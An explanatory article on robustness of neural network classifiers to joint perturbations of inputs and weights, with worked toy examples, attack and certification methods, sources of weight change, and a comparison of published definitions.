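# Joint adversarial perturbations of neural network inputs and weights: definitions, evidence and why they are rarely studied

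## Background: inputs, weights and adversarial perturbations

A neural network computes its answer from its input, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a photograph, and its weights, which are numbers set during training and then kept the same for every input. A small change to either can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Research on adversarial robustness studies how small that change can be and how to build networks that tolerate it. An input perturbation changes the input, a weight perturbation changes the weights, and a joint perturbation changes both for the same prediction. Most research treats inputs and weights separately.

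### A network small enough to compute by hand

A classifier takes an input $x$ and returns one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. The usual notation is $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Here is a classifier with two inputs, two classes (A and B) and eight weights:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+3x_2)$$
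$$s_A=1\cdot h_1+0\cdot h_2,\qquad s_B=0\cdot h_1+1\cdot h_2$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

For the input $x=(1,\,0.5)$, $h_1=1.5$ and $h_2=0.5$, so the scores are 1.5 for class A and 0.5 for class B. If A is the correct class, the margin, which is the correct class's score minus its rival's, is 1.0. A negative margin means the network misclassifies the input. Training lowers a loss, which grows as the answer gets worse, rather than raising the margin directly. With two classes, the standard loss is cross-entropy, which equals $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$. It is 0.31 here and 0.69 when the scores tie.

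Real classifiers do the same kind of arithmetic at a much larger scale. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image classifiers with between 3.5 million and 85.8 million parameters.

### Small changes to the input

An adversarial example is an input that looks legitimate to a person but that the network gets wrong. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by perturbing their inputs, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the name. Such perturbations take little computation to find, but random noise rarely produces them unless it is large. A network can therefore do well under ordinary noise and still fail under a worst-case perturbation.

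A perturbation is usually considered small if the perturbed input stays within a norm ball, the set of all points within a distance $\varepsilon_x$ of the original input. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each coordinate can change by up to $\varepsilon_x$ independently of the others, so in two dimensions the ball is a square. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the change can be at most $\varepsilon_x$, so the ball is a disc. For images, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 lets each pixel change by up to four steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

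In the small network the margin near $x$ is $3x_1-4x_2$, so the most harmful move lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. With $\varepsilon_x=0.1$ the worst point in the square is $(0.9,\,0.6)$, where the scores are 1.2 and 0.9. The margin drops to 0.3, and the output is still A. With $\varepsilon_x=0.15$ the worst point is $(0.85,\,0.65)$, where the scores are 1.05 and 1.10, and the output changes to B. The worst-case margin reaches zero at $\varepsilon_x=1/7$, or about 0.143.

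Nobody can read off the worst point of a large network like this, because the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) changes from place to place. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches for it in steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write the update for a perturbation $\delta$ as

$$\delta^{(i+1)}=\mathcal{P}\left(\delta^{(i)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(i)}),y\big)\right)$$

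where $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient in each coordinate, and $\mathcal{P}$ moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. On the small network with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\varepsilon_x=0.1$, PGD goes to $(-0.05,+0.05)$, then to $(-0.1,+0.1)$. A third step would overshoot, the projection undoes it, and the search stays in the corner.

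The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with a budget of 4/255 and found that the median image took three steps. Against networks with defences, a few images take thousands of steps, which is why the standard recommendation is to run at least 1,000.

The main defence turns the attack into part of training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it as a min-max problem:

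$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_x}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most on a given example. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of inputs and then updates the weights using the perturbed inputs. With this adversarial training, the group reached more than 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) under its strongest attacks.

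The assurance this gives depends on how well PGD solves the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Brau and colleagues point out that PGD only approximates the maximum, so training reduces a loss that may be below the true worst case. The clustering is good reason to expect that PGD comes close to the maximum, but it doesn't rule out a point with higher loss that every restart missed.

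### Attacks and certificates

A successful attack puts an upper bound on a network's robustness by showing that an error exists within a certain distance. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the prediction, which puts a lower bound on robustness.

The small network shows the bounds closing in on the truth. The attack at $(0.85,\,0.65)$ found an error at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.212. For a certificate, Brau and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant $L_f$, the largest factor by which the network can stretch a change in its input into a change in its scores. Under the $\ell_2$ norm no perturbation shorter than

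$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L_f}$$

can change the predicted class. The first layer of the small network stretches changes by at most 3.62, its largest singular value, while ReLU and the second layer add no stretching. That gives $1/(1.414\times3.62)\approx0.195$. The true distance to the nearest error is 0.2, between the two bounds. In a deep network the product of the layers' factors usually overestimates the stretching by a wide margin, and the certified distance shrinks accordingly.

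The usual measure for a whole test set is robust accuracy, the share of examples that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Suppose a network correctly classifies all 100 images in a test set, PGD then fools it on 45 of them, and a verifier (a program that searches for certificates) proves 30 others safe. Robust accuracy is then between 30% and 55%, because the other 25 images are undecided. The bounds are reversed in papers that report error instead of accuracy, such as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), where adversarial examples prove lower bounds on the error and certificates prove upper bounds.

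A wide gap can mean that the attack was weak or that the verifier was loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) stresses that a verifier relying on a crude approximation undercounts robust inputs, and that certified accuracy can drop merely because training and evaluation used different bounding methods. Exact verification would close the gap, but it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow.

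A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but a confidently wrong prediction can also be stable. Robust accuracy therefore counts an example only if the network classifies it correctly before any perturbation.

### How weights come to differ from the trained ones

All of this assumes that the network in use has exactly the weights that training produced. The weights are often different, for reasons ranging from sabotage to routine engineering.

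Deliberate tampering with weights is the closest parallel to an adversarial input. An attacker who can edit a model file can change any weight by any amount and choose the change with full knowledge of its effect. In a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev lists control over the model as one of attackers' capabilities, along with control over the training data and the ability to send queries.

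Memory faults change weights one bit at a time. Rahaman and colleagues list low supply voltage, ageing and radiation as accidental causes, and note that the memory can also be disturbed deliberately. The damage depends on which bit flips. Suppose the chip stores each weight of the small network as an 8-bit integer times a scale, so that the weight 2 in the first row becomes 127. Flipping the lowest bit gives 126, which stands for 1.98 and has no noticeable effect. Flipping the sign bit gives −1, which stands for −0.016. Then $h_1$ is zero, the margin is about −0.5, and the network outputs B even though the input is unchanged.

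How often bits flip by accident depends on the hardware. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of error logs from a system with 1,168 data-centre GPUs. The memory there corrects single-bit errors automatically, two-bit errors were rare, and the memory went over 30 times longer between logged errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. Accidental flips are probably a minor concern in such a system. They are a greater concern in small devices that run at reduced voltage, which saves energy but causes more bit errors.

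Unlike a fault, quantisation is intentional: engineers round each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid to save memory. *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) analyses a scheme in which a $b$-bit grid covers weights from $-w_{\max}$ to $w_{\max}$ in steps of $2w_{\max}/(2^b-1)$, so rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. In the first layer of the small network, $w_{\max}=3$, so eight bits keep every change below 0.012, while four bits allow changes of up to 0.2. With four bits, the weight 2 moves by the full 0.2 because it is exactly halfway between two grid points. A single large weight increases the step size for all the weights that share its grid.

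Analog hardware adds unintended noise to a network's weights. Some experimental chips save energy by storing each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and using the physics of the circuit to multiply. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) distinguishes programming error (the stored value differs from the intended one), read noise (the value differs at each evaluation) and drift over time. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) reports measurements of stored weights 10, 30 and 60 days after programming, which show that adjusting the read voltage largely compensates for the average drift but leaves a random part that varies from device to device.

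In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on such a chip one day after programming, and its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 37.4%. Weight errors caused only part of this drop, since the simulation also included the coarse converters that turn analog signals back into digital ones. Mathematically equivalent rearrangements of the computation raised accuracy to 82.9% without retraining. They write the weights' share of a layer's output error as $\Delta W\,u$, where $\Delta W$ is the error in the layer's weights and $u$ is its input. The same weight errors therefore do more harm on some inputs than on others.

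These causes need different perturbation budgets. Rounding changes many weights slightly, and an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the weights with radius $\varepsilon_w$ describes it well. A flipped sign bit changes one weight by a large amount, and a ball wide enough to contain that change would also allow every other weight to change as much. A limit on the number of changes is more natural for such faults. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), for example, limits how many weights the attacker can change and how many bits it can flip in each.

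### Changes before deployment and changes during use

Who can notice a weight change depends on when it happens. Quantisation and file tampering both happen before deployment. *Sentry* (2025) considers an attacker who alters a model on its way to the user, on the public hub that distributes it, or in the user's own storage, always before the processor loads it. The altered weights then stay fixed for every input, and the owner can at least test them or compare the file with a trusted record.

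Drift, read noise and memory faults arise while the network is running, and tampering can too. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrates deliberate bit flips in weights already in a graphics processor's memory. Checks on the weight file do not detect these changes. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a verifier that compares every weight file with a signed list of digital fingerprints before loading. It rejects files modified after signing, but it cannot detect weights that were already malicious when the list was signed, or changes to the running model after the check.

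Regardless of when the weights are altered, the network still has to process inputs, and some of those may also be adversarial. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* that earlier work had discussed input and weight perturbations explicitly but separately. The small network passes a separate test for each. With the trained weights and an input budget of $\varepsilon_x=0.1$, its margin never falls below 0.3. With the original input and a budget of $\varepsilon_w=0.1$ on each of the eight weights, its smallest margin is also 0.3, from scores of 1.15 and 0.85. These two results don't establish whether the network withstands both kinds of change together.

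## How robustness to joint perturbations is defined

A network is jointly robust at an input $x$ if it gives the right class for every allowed pair of perturbed input and perturbed weights. Write $B_{\varepsilon_x}(x)$ for the inputs within $\varepsilon_x$ of $x$, $B_{\varepsilon_w}(\theta)$ for the weights within $\varepsilon_w$ of the trained ones, and $[f_\theta(x)]_i$ for the score of class $i$. If $y$ is the correct class, joint robustness means that

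$$[f_{\theta'}(x')]_y>[f_{\theta'}(x')]_i\quad\text{for all }x'\in B_{\varepsilon_x}(x),\ \text{all }\theta'\in B_{\varepsilon_w}(\theta)\ \text{and all }i\neq y.$$

Equivalently, the margin over every other class remains positive under the worst pair of input and weight perturbations. Tsai and colleagues call this property non-singular robustness and use $\ell_\infty$ balls to bound both perturbations.

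The usual definition of robustness, also used in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), is the same statement with the weights fixed at $\theta$. Fixing the input gives robustness to weight perturbations. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) measures this by the smallest weight perturbation that changes a prediction, the counterpart of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

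Joint robustness implies robustness to input perturbations alone and to weight perturbations alone, because each perturbation ball contains its centre. Setting $\theta'=\theta$ gives the input-only definition, and setting $x'=x$ gives the weight-only one. The converse is false, and the small network from the background section is a counterexample. When only the input or only the weights are perturbed, with a budget of 0.1, its margin never falls below 0.3. When both are perturbed, each with that budget, the worst input is $(0.9,\,0.6)$ and the worst weights make both hidden values 1.05. The scores are then 0.84 for A and 1.26 for B, so the margin is −0.42.

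That failure is easy to predict by adding the losses from the two one-sided results. Each perturbation alone reduces the margin of 1.0 by 0.7, so together they should reduce it by about 1.4, and the actual reduction is 1.42. But adding the losses can also wrongly suggest that a network is robust to the joint perturbation.

### When adding the losses goes wrong

Suppose a linear classifier in 10 dimensions computes the score $w\cdot x$ and is correct when the score is positive, so the score is the margin. Let $w=x=(1,0,\dots,0)$, which gives a margin of 1, and let both $\ell_\infty$ budgets be 0.3.

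If only the input changes, the last nine coordinates have no effect because their weights are zero. Lowering the first coordinate to 0.7 leaves a margin of 0.7. If only the weights change, the same reasoning applies with inputs and weights swapped, and the margin is again 0.7. Each perturbation alone reduces the margin by 0.3, so adding the two reductions predicts a joint margin of 0.4.

If both change, the last nine coordinates start to matter. An attacker can raise each of those inputs to 0.3 and lower the matching weight to −0.3, which contributes −0.09 per coordinate. The first coordinate contributes $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. The joint worst case is

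$$0.49-9\times0.09=-0.32,$$

so the classifier fails even though the sum of the losses suggested a comfortable margin.

For general budgets up to 1, the worst-case margin is

$$(1-\varepsilon_x)(1-\varepsilon_w)-9\,\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_w \;=\; 1-\varepsilon_x-\varepsilon_w-8\,\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_w.$$

The last part, the cross term, contains the product of the two budgets. It is zero if either budget is zero, so no test that changes only the inputs or only the weights can measure it. Here it consists of $+\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_w$ from the first coordinate, where the overlap between the two reductions slightly helps the defender, and $-9\,\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_w$ from the others.

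A one-sided radius is the budget at which the margin reaches zero when the other budget is zero. Here, both one-sided radii are 1. The joint radius with equal budgets solves $1-2r-8r^2=0$, so $r=0.25$. In $d$ dimensions, the same calculation gives $r=1/(1+\sqrt{d-1})$. With 10,001 dimensions, the joint radius is about 0.01, while both one-sided radii are still 1.

I would not treat these numbers as typical of real networks, because the example has as many idle coordinates as possible and $\ell_\infty$ budgets let each of them change by the full amount. Under Euclidean budgets of 0.3, the same classifier keeps a joint margin of 0.49, more than the 0.4 expected from adding the losses. Its equal-budget radius is 0.71 in any number of dimensions from two up. The gap between one-sided and joint robustness therefore depends heavily on the norm used for the budgets, although the joint radius is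 smaller than 1 in both cases.

### The safe region

A joint budget is a pair of numbers, so a single radius can't fully describe joint robustness. Each pair is a point on a plane with $\varepsilon_x$ on one axis and $\varepsilon_w$ on the other. A point is safe if the network withstands every perturbation within both budgets. Shrinking either budget only removes options from the attacker, so every point below and to the left of a safe point is also safe. The boundary of the safe region therefore never rises from left to right, and it meets the axes at the one-sided radii.

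In the 10-dimensional example the curve is

$$\varepsilon_w=\frac{1-\varepsilon_x}{1+8\,\varepsilon_x}.$$

The tolerable weight budget is 1 when the input budget is zero, and it falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 at input budgets of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. This boundary bends towards the origin and encloses an area of about 0.18. If the losses simply added, the boundary would be the straight line $\varepsilon_x+\varepsilon_w=1$, which encloses an area of 0.5. Someone who treated the one-sided results as independent guarantees would assume that the whole unit square was safe.

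For a test set, each point of the plane has a robust accuracy rather than a yes-or-no result. Tsai and colleagues plot accuracy under attack over a grid of budget pairs and summarise each plot by an area-under-the-curve score. The score helps rank networks, but it depends on where the grid stops. Extending the weight axis, for instance, makes accuracy under large weight changes count for more. The equal-budget radius has a similar weakness, because a change of 0.1 in pixel brightness and a change of 0.1 in a weight have no common unit.

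### One altered network or a new one for every input

The definition so far concerns one input. Applying it separately to each input in a test set gives the attacker a fresh weight change every time. In many settings the attacker has to choose one altered network and use it on all of them. For $n$ examples with loss $L$, the two versions satisfy

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\theta'}\max_{x_i'}L\big(f_{\theta'}(x_i'),y_i\big)\;\ge\;\max_{\theta'}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x_i'}L\big(f_{\theta'}(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

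On the left, the maximum over weights is inside the average, so the worst-case weights can differ from one example to the next. The right side takes the maximum outside the average, which means choosing a single set of weights that is worst for the examples on average.

The difference can be large. Suppose a classifier outputs A when its input is above a trained threshold of 0 and B when it is below. The test set has two examples, +1 (correct answer A) and −1 (correct answer B), and the threshold and each input can move by up to 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.6 and lowering the first input to 0.4 causes an error, as does lowering the threshold to −0.6 and raising the second input to −0.4. No single threshold can cause both errors, because the first requires raising it and the second requires lowering it. Robust accuracy is therefore 0% if the threshold can be chosen separately for each input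 and 50% if both inputs must share one.

A tampered model file or a quantised network applies the same altered weights to every input, so the definition with a shared weight perturbation fits. Read noise in analog hardware differs at each evaluation, which is closer to a separate perturbation for each input. The separate definition is also safer for a certificate, because if the prediction for each input withstands the worst weight perturbation for that input, it also withstands any shared one.

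*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) uses the shared version in training. Each training step looks for one weight change $v$ for the whole batch and one input change for each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\varepsilon_x}L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

The paper says the two maximisations "are not exchangeable" because $v$ depends on the whole batch. More precisely, the maximum over $v$ cannot move inside the average. However, if all the input changes are treated as a single variable, the two maxima can be swapped without changing the value.

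The formula is also relevant to a disagreement about adversarial training on weight perturbations alone. Tsai and colleagues consider it not meaningful, because the minimum and the maximum would both be over the weights. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) calls it only "not straightforward". Writing $v$ as a separate variable seems to me to remove the conceptual objection, because training sets the centre $\theta$ while the attack sets the displacement $v$ from it. This doesn't establish that the problem can be solved well.

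This method perturbs the weights only during training. The procedure subtracts $v$ after each update, and the finished network runs with unperturbed weights. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) likewise describes adversarial weight perturbation as a way to find flat regions of the loss, and it defines certified robustness with respect to input changes only. A paper can thus use both kinds of perturbation without making any claim about joint robustness at deployment.

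In a backdoor attack, the attacker also has to use the same input change, called a trigger, on many inputs, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation can be different for each input. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2020) covers both cases with one objective. The attacker picks a single poisoned model and then a new input change for each target input. If the input change and the target class must be the same for all inputs, the attack becomes a backdoor attack.

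### Weight changes that have to go unnoticed

In the basic definition, the two perturbations work together and are limited only by their budgets. The altered weights may well ruin the network on ordinary inputs, which its owner would notice in a routine accuracy test. By contrast, *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) notes that an input attack leaves the model unchanged and therefore has no effect on benign samples.

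Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, define attacks on weights so that they must be hard to notice. They call a new set of weights adversarial if it is close to the original, has almost the same accuracy on normal inputs, and makes the network much less robust to input perturbations. They score an attack by its adversarial rate, $\gamma_1(1-\gamma_2)$, where $\gamma_1$ is the fraction of the original accuracy that remains and $\gamma_2$ is the fraction of the original robustness that remains, both capped at 1. A perfect attack has a rate of 1. If an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 88% and robust accuracy from 50% to 5%, then $\gamma_1\approx0.98$, $\gamma_2=0.1$ and the rate is about 0.88.

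Robustness is measured both as ordinary robust accuracy at a fixed input budget and as an estimated distance to the nearest error. The estimate divides the margin by the size of its gradient, which takes little compute but is accurate only where the network is nearly linear. The choice of measure matters because an attack can shorten the average distance considerably while most inputs are still classified correctly at a given budget.

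The 10-dimensional classifier shows how a network can lose its robustness while its ordinary behaviour stays the same. If the first weight stays at 1 and the other nine are lowered to −0.3, the score at $x$ is still exactly 1, because those nine inputs are zero. However, an input perturbation of size $r$ now leaves a margin of only $1-r-9\times0.3\,r=1-3.7r$, so the input radius falls from 1 to 0.27. With an input budget of 0.3, the margin is −0.11. Keeping the clean score intact makes this attack weaker than the unrestricted one, which reaches −0.32, but it still succeeds.

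Any attack of this kind on a given input also disproves joint robustness at that input, because the altered weights and the perturbed input form a pair inside the budgets. But a failure of joint robustness doesn't imply that such an attack exists. If the input budget is zero, for example, a large enough weight change can break the prediction, but an attack of this kind is impossible because it has to keep that same prediction correct. Joint robustness is therefore the stronger guarantee, and a joint attack that ignores clean accuracy is weaker evidence of a practical threat.

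Yu and colleagues also define narrower versions of the attack. One aims to weaken the network on a single chosen sample. Another aims to weaken it on one class while the other classes keep their accuracy and robustness. A third aims to make the network misclassify unperturbed inputs from one class while the other classes stay robust.

### Random weight noise

Some weight changes come from chip noise rather than an attacker. Hardware studies usually draw this noise at random and report average accuracy, since assuming that it always takes the worst possible form would be excessive. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026) compares this practice with a worst-case search on chips that store weights in analog memory. A procedure called write-verify keeps every stored weight within a set tolerance of its target, and the search looks for the combination of errors within that tolerance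 that leaves the fewest correct predictions. On representative networks, the worst-case error approached 100%. Techniques that improved average accuracy could also be surprisingly ineffective against the worst case.

A buyer of many such chips can use the average to estimate how they will perform overall. The worst case shows what an attacker could do within the same tolerance, or how bad an unlucky chip could in principle be, but it doesn't measure how likely such a chip is.

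In an intermediate case of joint perturbation, the weights vary at random and an attacker chooses the input. The result depends on whether the attacker knows the noise. Suppose each weight of the 10-dimensional classifier gets independent noise, uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, and the input budget is 0.3.

- If the attacker sees the noisy weights before choosing the input, the margin averages about 0.3 and is negative in about 1.3% of draws.
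- If the attacker has to choose the input first, errors occur in fewer than one draw in 10,000.

For comparison, the attacker who controls both sides succeeds every time. In the notation of probability, with $v$ as the noise, the chance of staying correct is

$$\Pr_v\big[\text{correct for all }x'\big]\;\le\;\min_{x'}\Pr_v\big[\text{correct at }x'\big].$$

The order makes no difference in the fully adversarial definition, since "for every input and every weight change" means the same as "for every weight change and every input". If either the input or the weight change is random, the order matters and is part of the threat model. Programming errors mostly stay the same after the chip leaves the factory, so an attacker with access to the chip might learn them and choose inputs accordingly, as in the left-hand version, but the attacker can't see read noise in advance.

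### Why weight budgets are hard to choose

An input budget has a fairly natural meaning, at least for images, because people can look at the perturbed picture and judge whether it still shows the same thing. A weight budget is harder to interpret because people can't judge perturbed weights by looking at them, and because different weights can compute exactly the same function.

The network $w_2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ outputs 1 at $x=1$ with weights $(w_1,w_2)=(1,1)$ and also with weights $(10,\,0.1)$. The two versions agree on every input, because multiplying the weight before a ReLU by 10 and dividing the one after it by 10 cancels out. If each weight can change by up to $\varepsilon_w=0.1$, however, the worst-case output at $x=1$ is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ for $(1,1)$ and $9.9\times0=0$ for $(10,\,0.1)$, since a change of 0.1 can reduce the second weight to zero.

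The two networks compute the same function, so they are equally robust to input changes. But robustness to weight changes within a fixed absolute limit depends on which weights represent the function, and so does joint robustness. A developer could therefore improve the measured result by rebalancing the layers, without changing any prediction the network makes with unperturbed weights.

**Absolute budgets** limit each weight's change to a fixed amount. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) uses an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the trained weights and justifies it by the limits on an attacker or by rounding errors. Its rounding example is a weight of $1.49\times10^{-8}$ that changes by about 33%, or about five billionths, when it moves from a 16-bit to an 8-bit device. A change that small would fit in almost any absolute ball, so the example is little help in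 choosing the ball's size. An absolute budget is right when the disturbance has a fixed size, and in that case $(10,\,0.1)$ really is the more fragile network.

**Relative budgets** scale with the weights. The training method with the shared change $v$ limits the norm of each layer's change to a fraction $\gamma$ of the norm of that layer's weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* justifies this limit on the grounds that typical weight sizes differ between layers and that scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. With a 10% relative budget, both versions of the small example have a worst case of 0.81.

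A budget for a whole layer doesn't completely remove the problem. Suppose two hidden units each have an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, so the output at $x=1$ is 2. If only the first layer can change, by up to 10% of its Euclidean norm, the output falls to 1.8 at worst. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the layer's norm from 1.41 to 10.05. The budget is then large enough to reduce the second unit's incoming weight to zero, and the output can fall to 0.99. Limiting each weight's change to a percentage of its own size would avoid this, but then a zero weight could never change.

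Physical mechanisms often fall between the absolute and relative cases. In quantisation, for instance, a weight's possible error depends on the largest weight that shares its grid. The budget in Yu and colleagues' attack can represent such cases because it gives every parameter its own limit.

**Bit-count budgets**, which suit memory faults, limit how many stored bits change but set no separate limit on the size of the change. The result depends on the number format, since the same flip can be harmless in one format and very damaging in another. These budgets also treat all bits as equally available, although a real attacker may only be able to reach certain memory cells.

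**Behaviour-based budgets** ignore the weights' numerical values and limit the change in the network's outputs. Pang and colleagues allow any altered weights $\theta'$ for which the average output change on a reference set $R$ is at most $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big[\,|f_{\theta'}(x)-f_\theta(x)|\,\big]\le\delta.$$

Rescaling makes no difference to this budget, and it matches what an owner can test without access to the original weights, but it only limits behaviour on the reference set. If the only reference input for the 10-dimensional classifier is $x$ itself, the attacker can change the last nine weights by any amount without affecting the reference output. The classifier then fails for every positive input budget, even with $\delta=0$. A reference set that covered all 10 directions would prevent this in a linear classifier, but a deep network can change in far more ways between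 the reference inputs.

The comparison below applies each kind of budget to the 10-dimensional classifier, with the input budget fixed at 0.3. The bit-flip case assumes 8-bit storage, with the integer 127 representing a weight of 1.

| Allowed change to the weights | Worst-case joint margin |
|---|---:|
| Each weight moves by up to 0.3 | −0.32 |
| The whole layer moves by up to 30% of its Euclidean norm | 0.36 |
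| Each weight moves by up to 30% of its own size | 0.49 |
| One stored bit flips | −0.01 |
| Any change that leaves the score at $x$ exactly 1 | No lower limit |

The same classifier at the same input is safe under two of these budgets and unsafe under three others. A claim of joint robustness therefore means little unless it states the weight budget, and results under different kinds of budget aren't comparable even when the reported number is the same.

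The definition also depends on what counts as one weight. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, separates stored parameters from the connections that use them. A convolutional layer uses one stored number at many places in an image, so a fault in that number changes every connection that uses it. Giving each connection its own perturbation budget would allow combinations of changes that no memory fault could produce.

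### Published formulations compared

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, offer a general formula for backdoor attacks, weight attacks and adversarial examples. With $y'$ as the label the attacker wants, it is

$$\min_{x',\,\theta'}\;S(x,x';\theta,\theta')+C(x,y;\theta,\theta')+I(x',y';\theta,\theta').$$

The term $S$ penalises conspicuous changes, $C$ penalises errors on normal inputs, and $I$ is low when the attack gets the label it wants. Choosing these terms gives the familiar attacks:

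- For adversarial examples, $S$ measures only the input change and $I$ evaluates the original network on the perturbed input.
- For backdoor attacks, $S$ also measures only the input change, but $I$ evaluates the altered network. There is no penalty for moving away from the original weights, because the attack happens during training and needs no finished network to start from.
- For weight attacks, $S$ measures both changes and $I$ evaluates the altered network on the perturbed input.

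The weight-attack version therefore covers both joint perturbations and attacks that leave the input unchanged. It requires the altered network to behave normally on clean inputs, so it is closer to the definition of Yu and colleagues than to the basic joint definition.

The formula describes how an attacker searches but is less suited to defining robustness. Because it adds penalties together, an attack that is effective enough can offset the penalty for a larger change, whereas a budget is a hard limit. Pang and colleagues also replace budgets with penalties, arguing that choosing the limits amounts to choosing the penalty weights. That correspondence isn't guaranteed for the non-convex losses of deep networks, and some solutions within a budget may not minimise any weighted sum. More importantly, robustness is a claim about every pair of input and weight changes within the budgets, and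 finding a low value of the formula proves only that an attack exists.

Wurm makes that claim explicit in a problem called WSAFE, which is to decide whether the output is in a safe set for all allowed parameters and inputs. If the allowed inputs form an $\ell_\infty$ ball and the safe set contains the outputs where the correct class wins, this is exactly the joint definition. The attacker's counterpart, WFAULT, is to decide whether some allowed pair of parameters and input produces an output in an unsafe set.

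The published formulations also differ in what they count as an error. Tsai and colleagues count any wrong class, while Pang and colleagues count only a particular wrong class, which is harder for an attacker to produce when there are more than two classes. A network can therefore withstand every attack targeting one class and still fail Tsai and colleagues' definition.

| Formulation | What varies | What the budget limits | Who moves when | What counts as success |
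|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | The input, with the weights of one layer or of all layers | Each input coordinate and each weight, by a fixed amount that can differ between layers | The attack updates input and weights in the same PGD step | A rival class outscores the correct one |
| Pang and colleagues | One poisoned model, with a new input change for each target | The distance from each original input, and the average output change on a reference set | The search alternates between model and input; in use, the poisoned model comes first and the inputs follow | The model gives each target input the class the attacker chose |
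| Yu and colleagues | One altered set of weights, then inputs near each sample | Each weight by its own amount, and each input by a norm ball | The weights change first, and input attacks follow | Accuracy stays almost the same while robustness to input changes collapses |
| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | One weight change per training batch, with an input change for each example | Each layer's change relative to its norm, and each input by a norm ball | Training alternates between input and weight changes, updates the network, then removes the weight change | The batch has a high average loss, which training then lowers |
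| Wurm | Stored parameters, which several connections may share, and the input | Each parameter by its own interval, and the input by linear constraints | Order makes no difference | For an attacker, one pair gives an unsafe output; for a certifier, every pair gives a safe one |

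## Research that perturbs only the inputs or only the weights

Studies that perturb only the inputs or only the weights set the budget for the other to zero, so each measures robustness along one axis of the plane of budget pairs. Research on input perturbations is older, and its researchers have agreed on a common test. Researchers who perturb weights have found some startling attacks, but they use several budgets and several measures of success.

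### Input perturbations, with the weights held fixed

Biggio and colleagues treated evasion as an optimisation problem over the input of a trained classifier. To try to explain adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues treated the network as a chain of layers, bounded how much each layer could amplify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were very large, according to Brau and colleagues. Those bounds depend on the weights, which the analysis holds constant.

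Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of many defences that followed. Most of the others withstood the attacks available at the time but later failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found that the original evaluations had overstated robustness, often by more than ten percentage points. The weak attacks in those evaluations had given loose upper bounds on robust accuracy.

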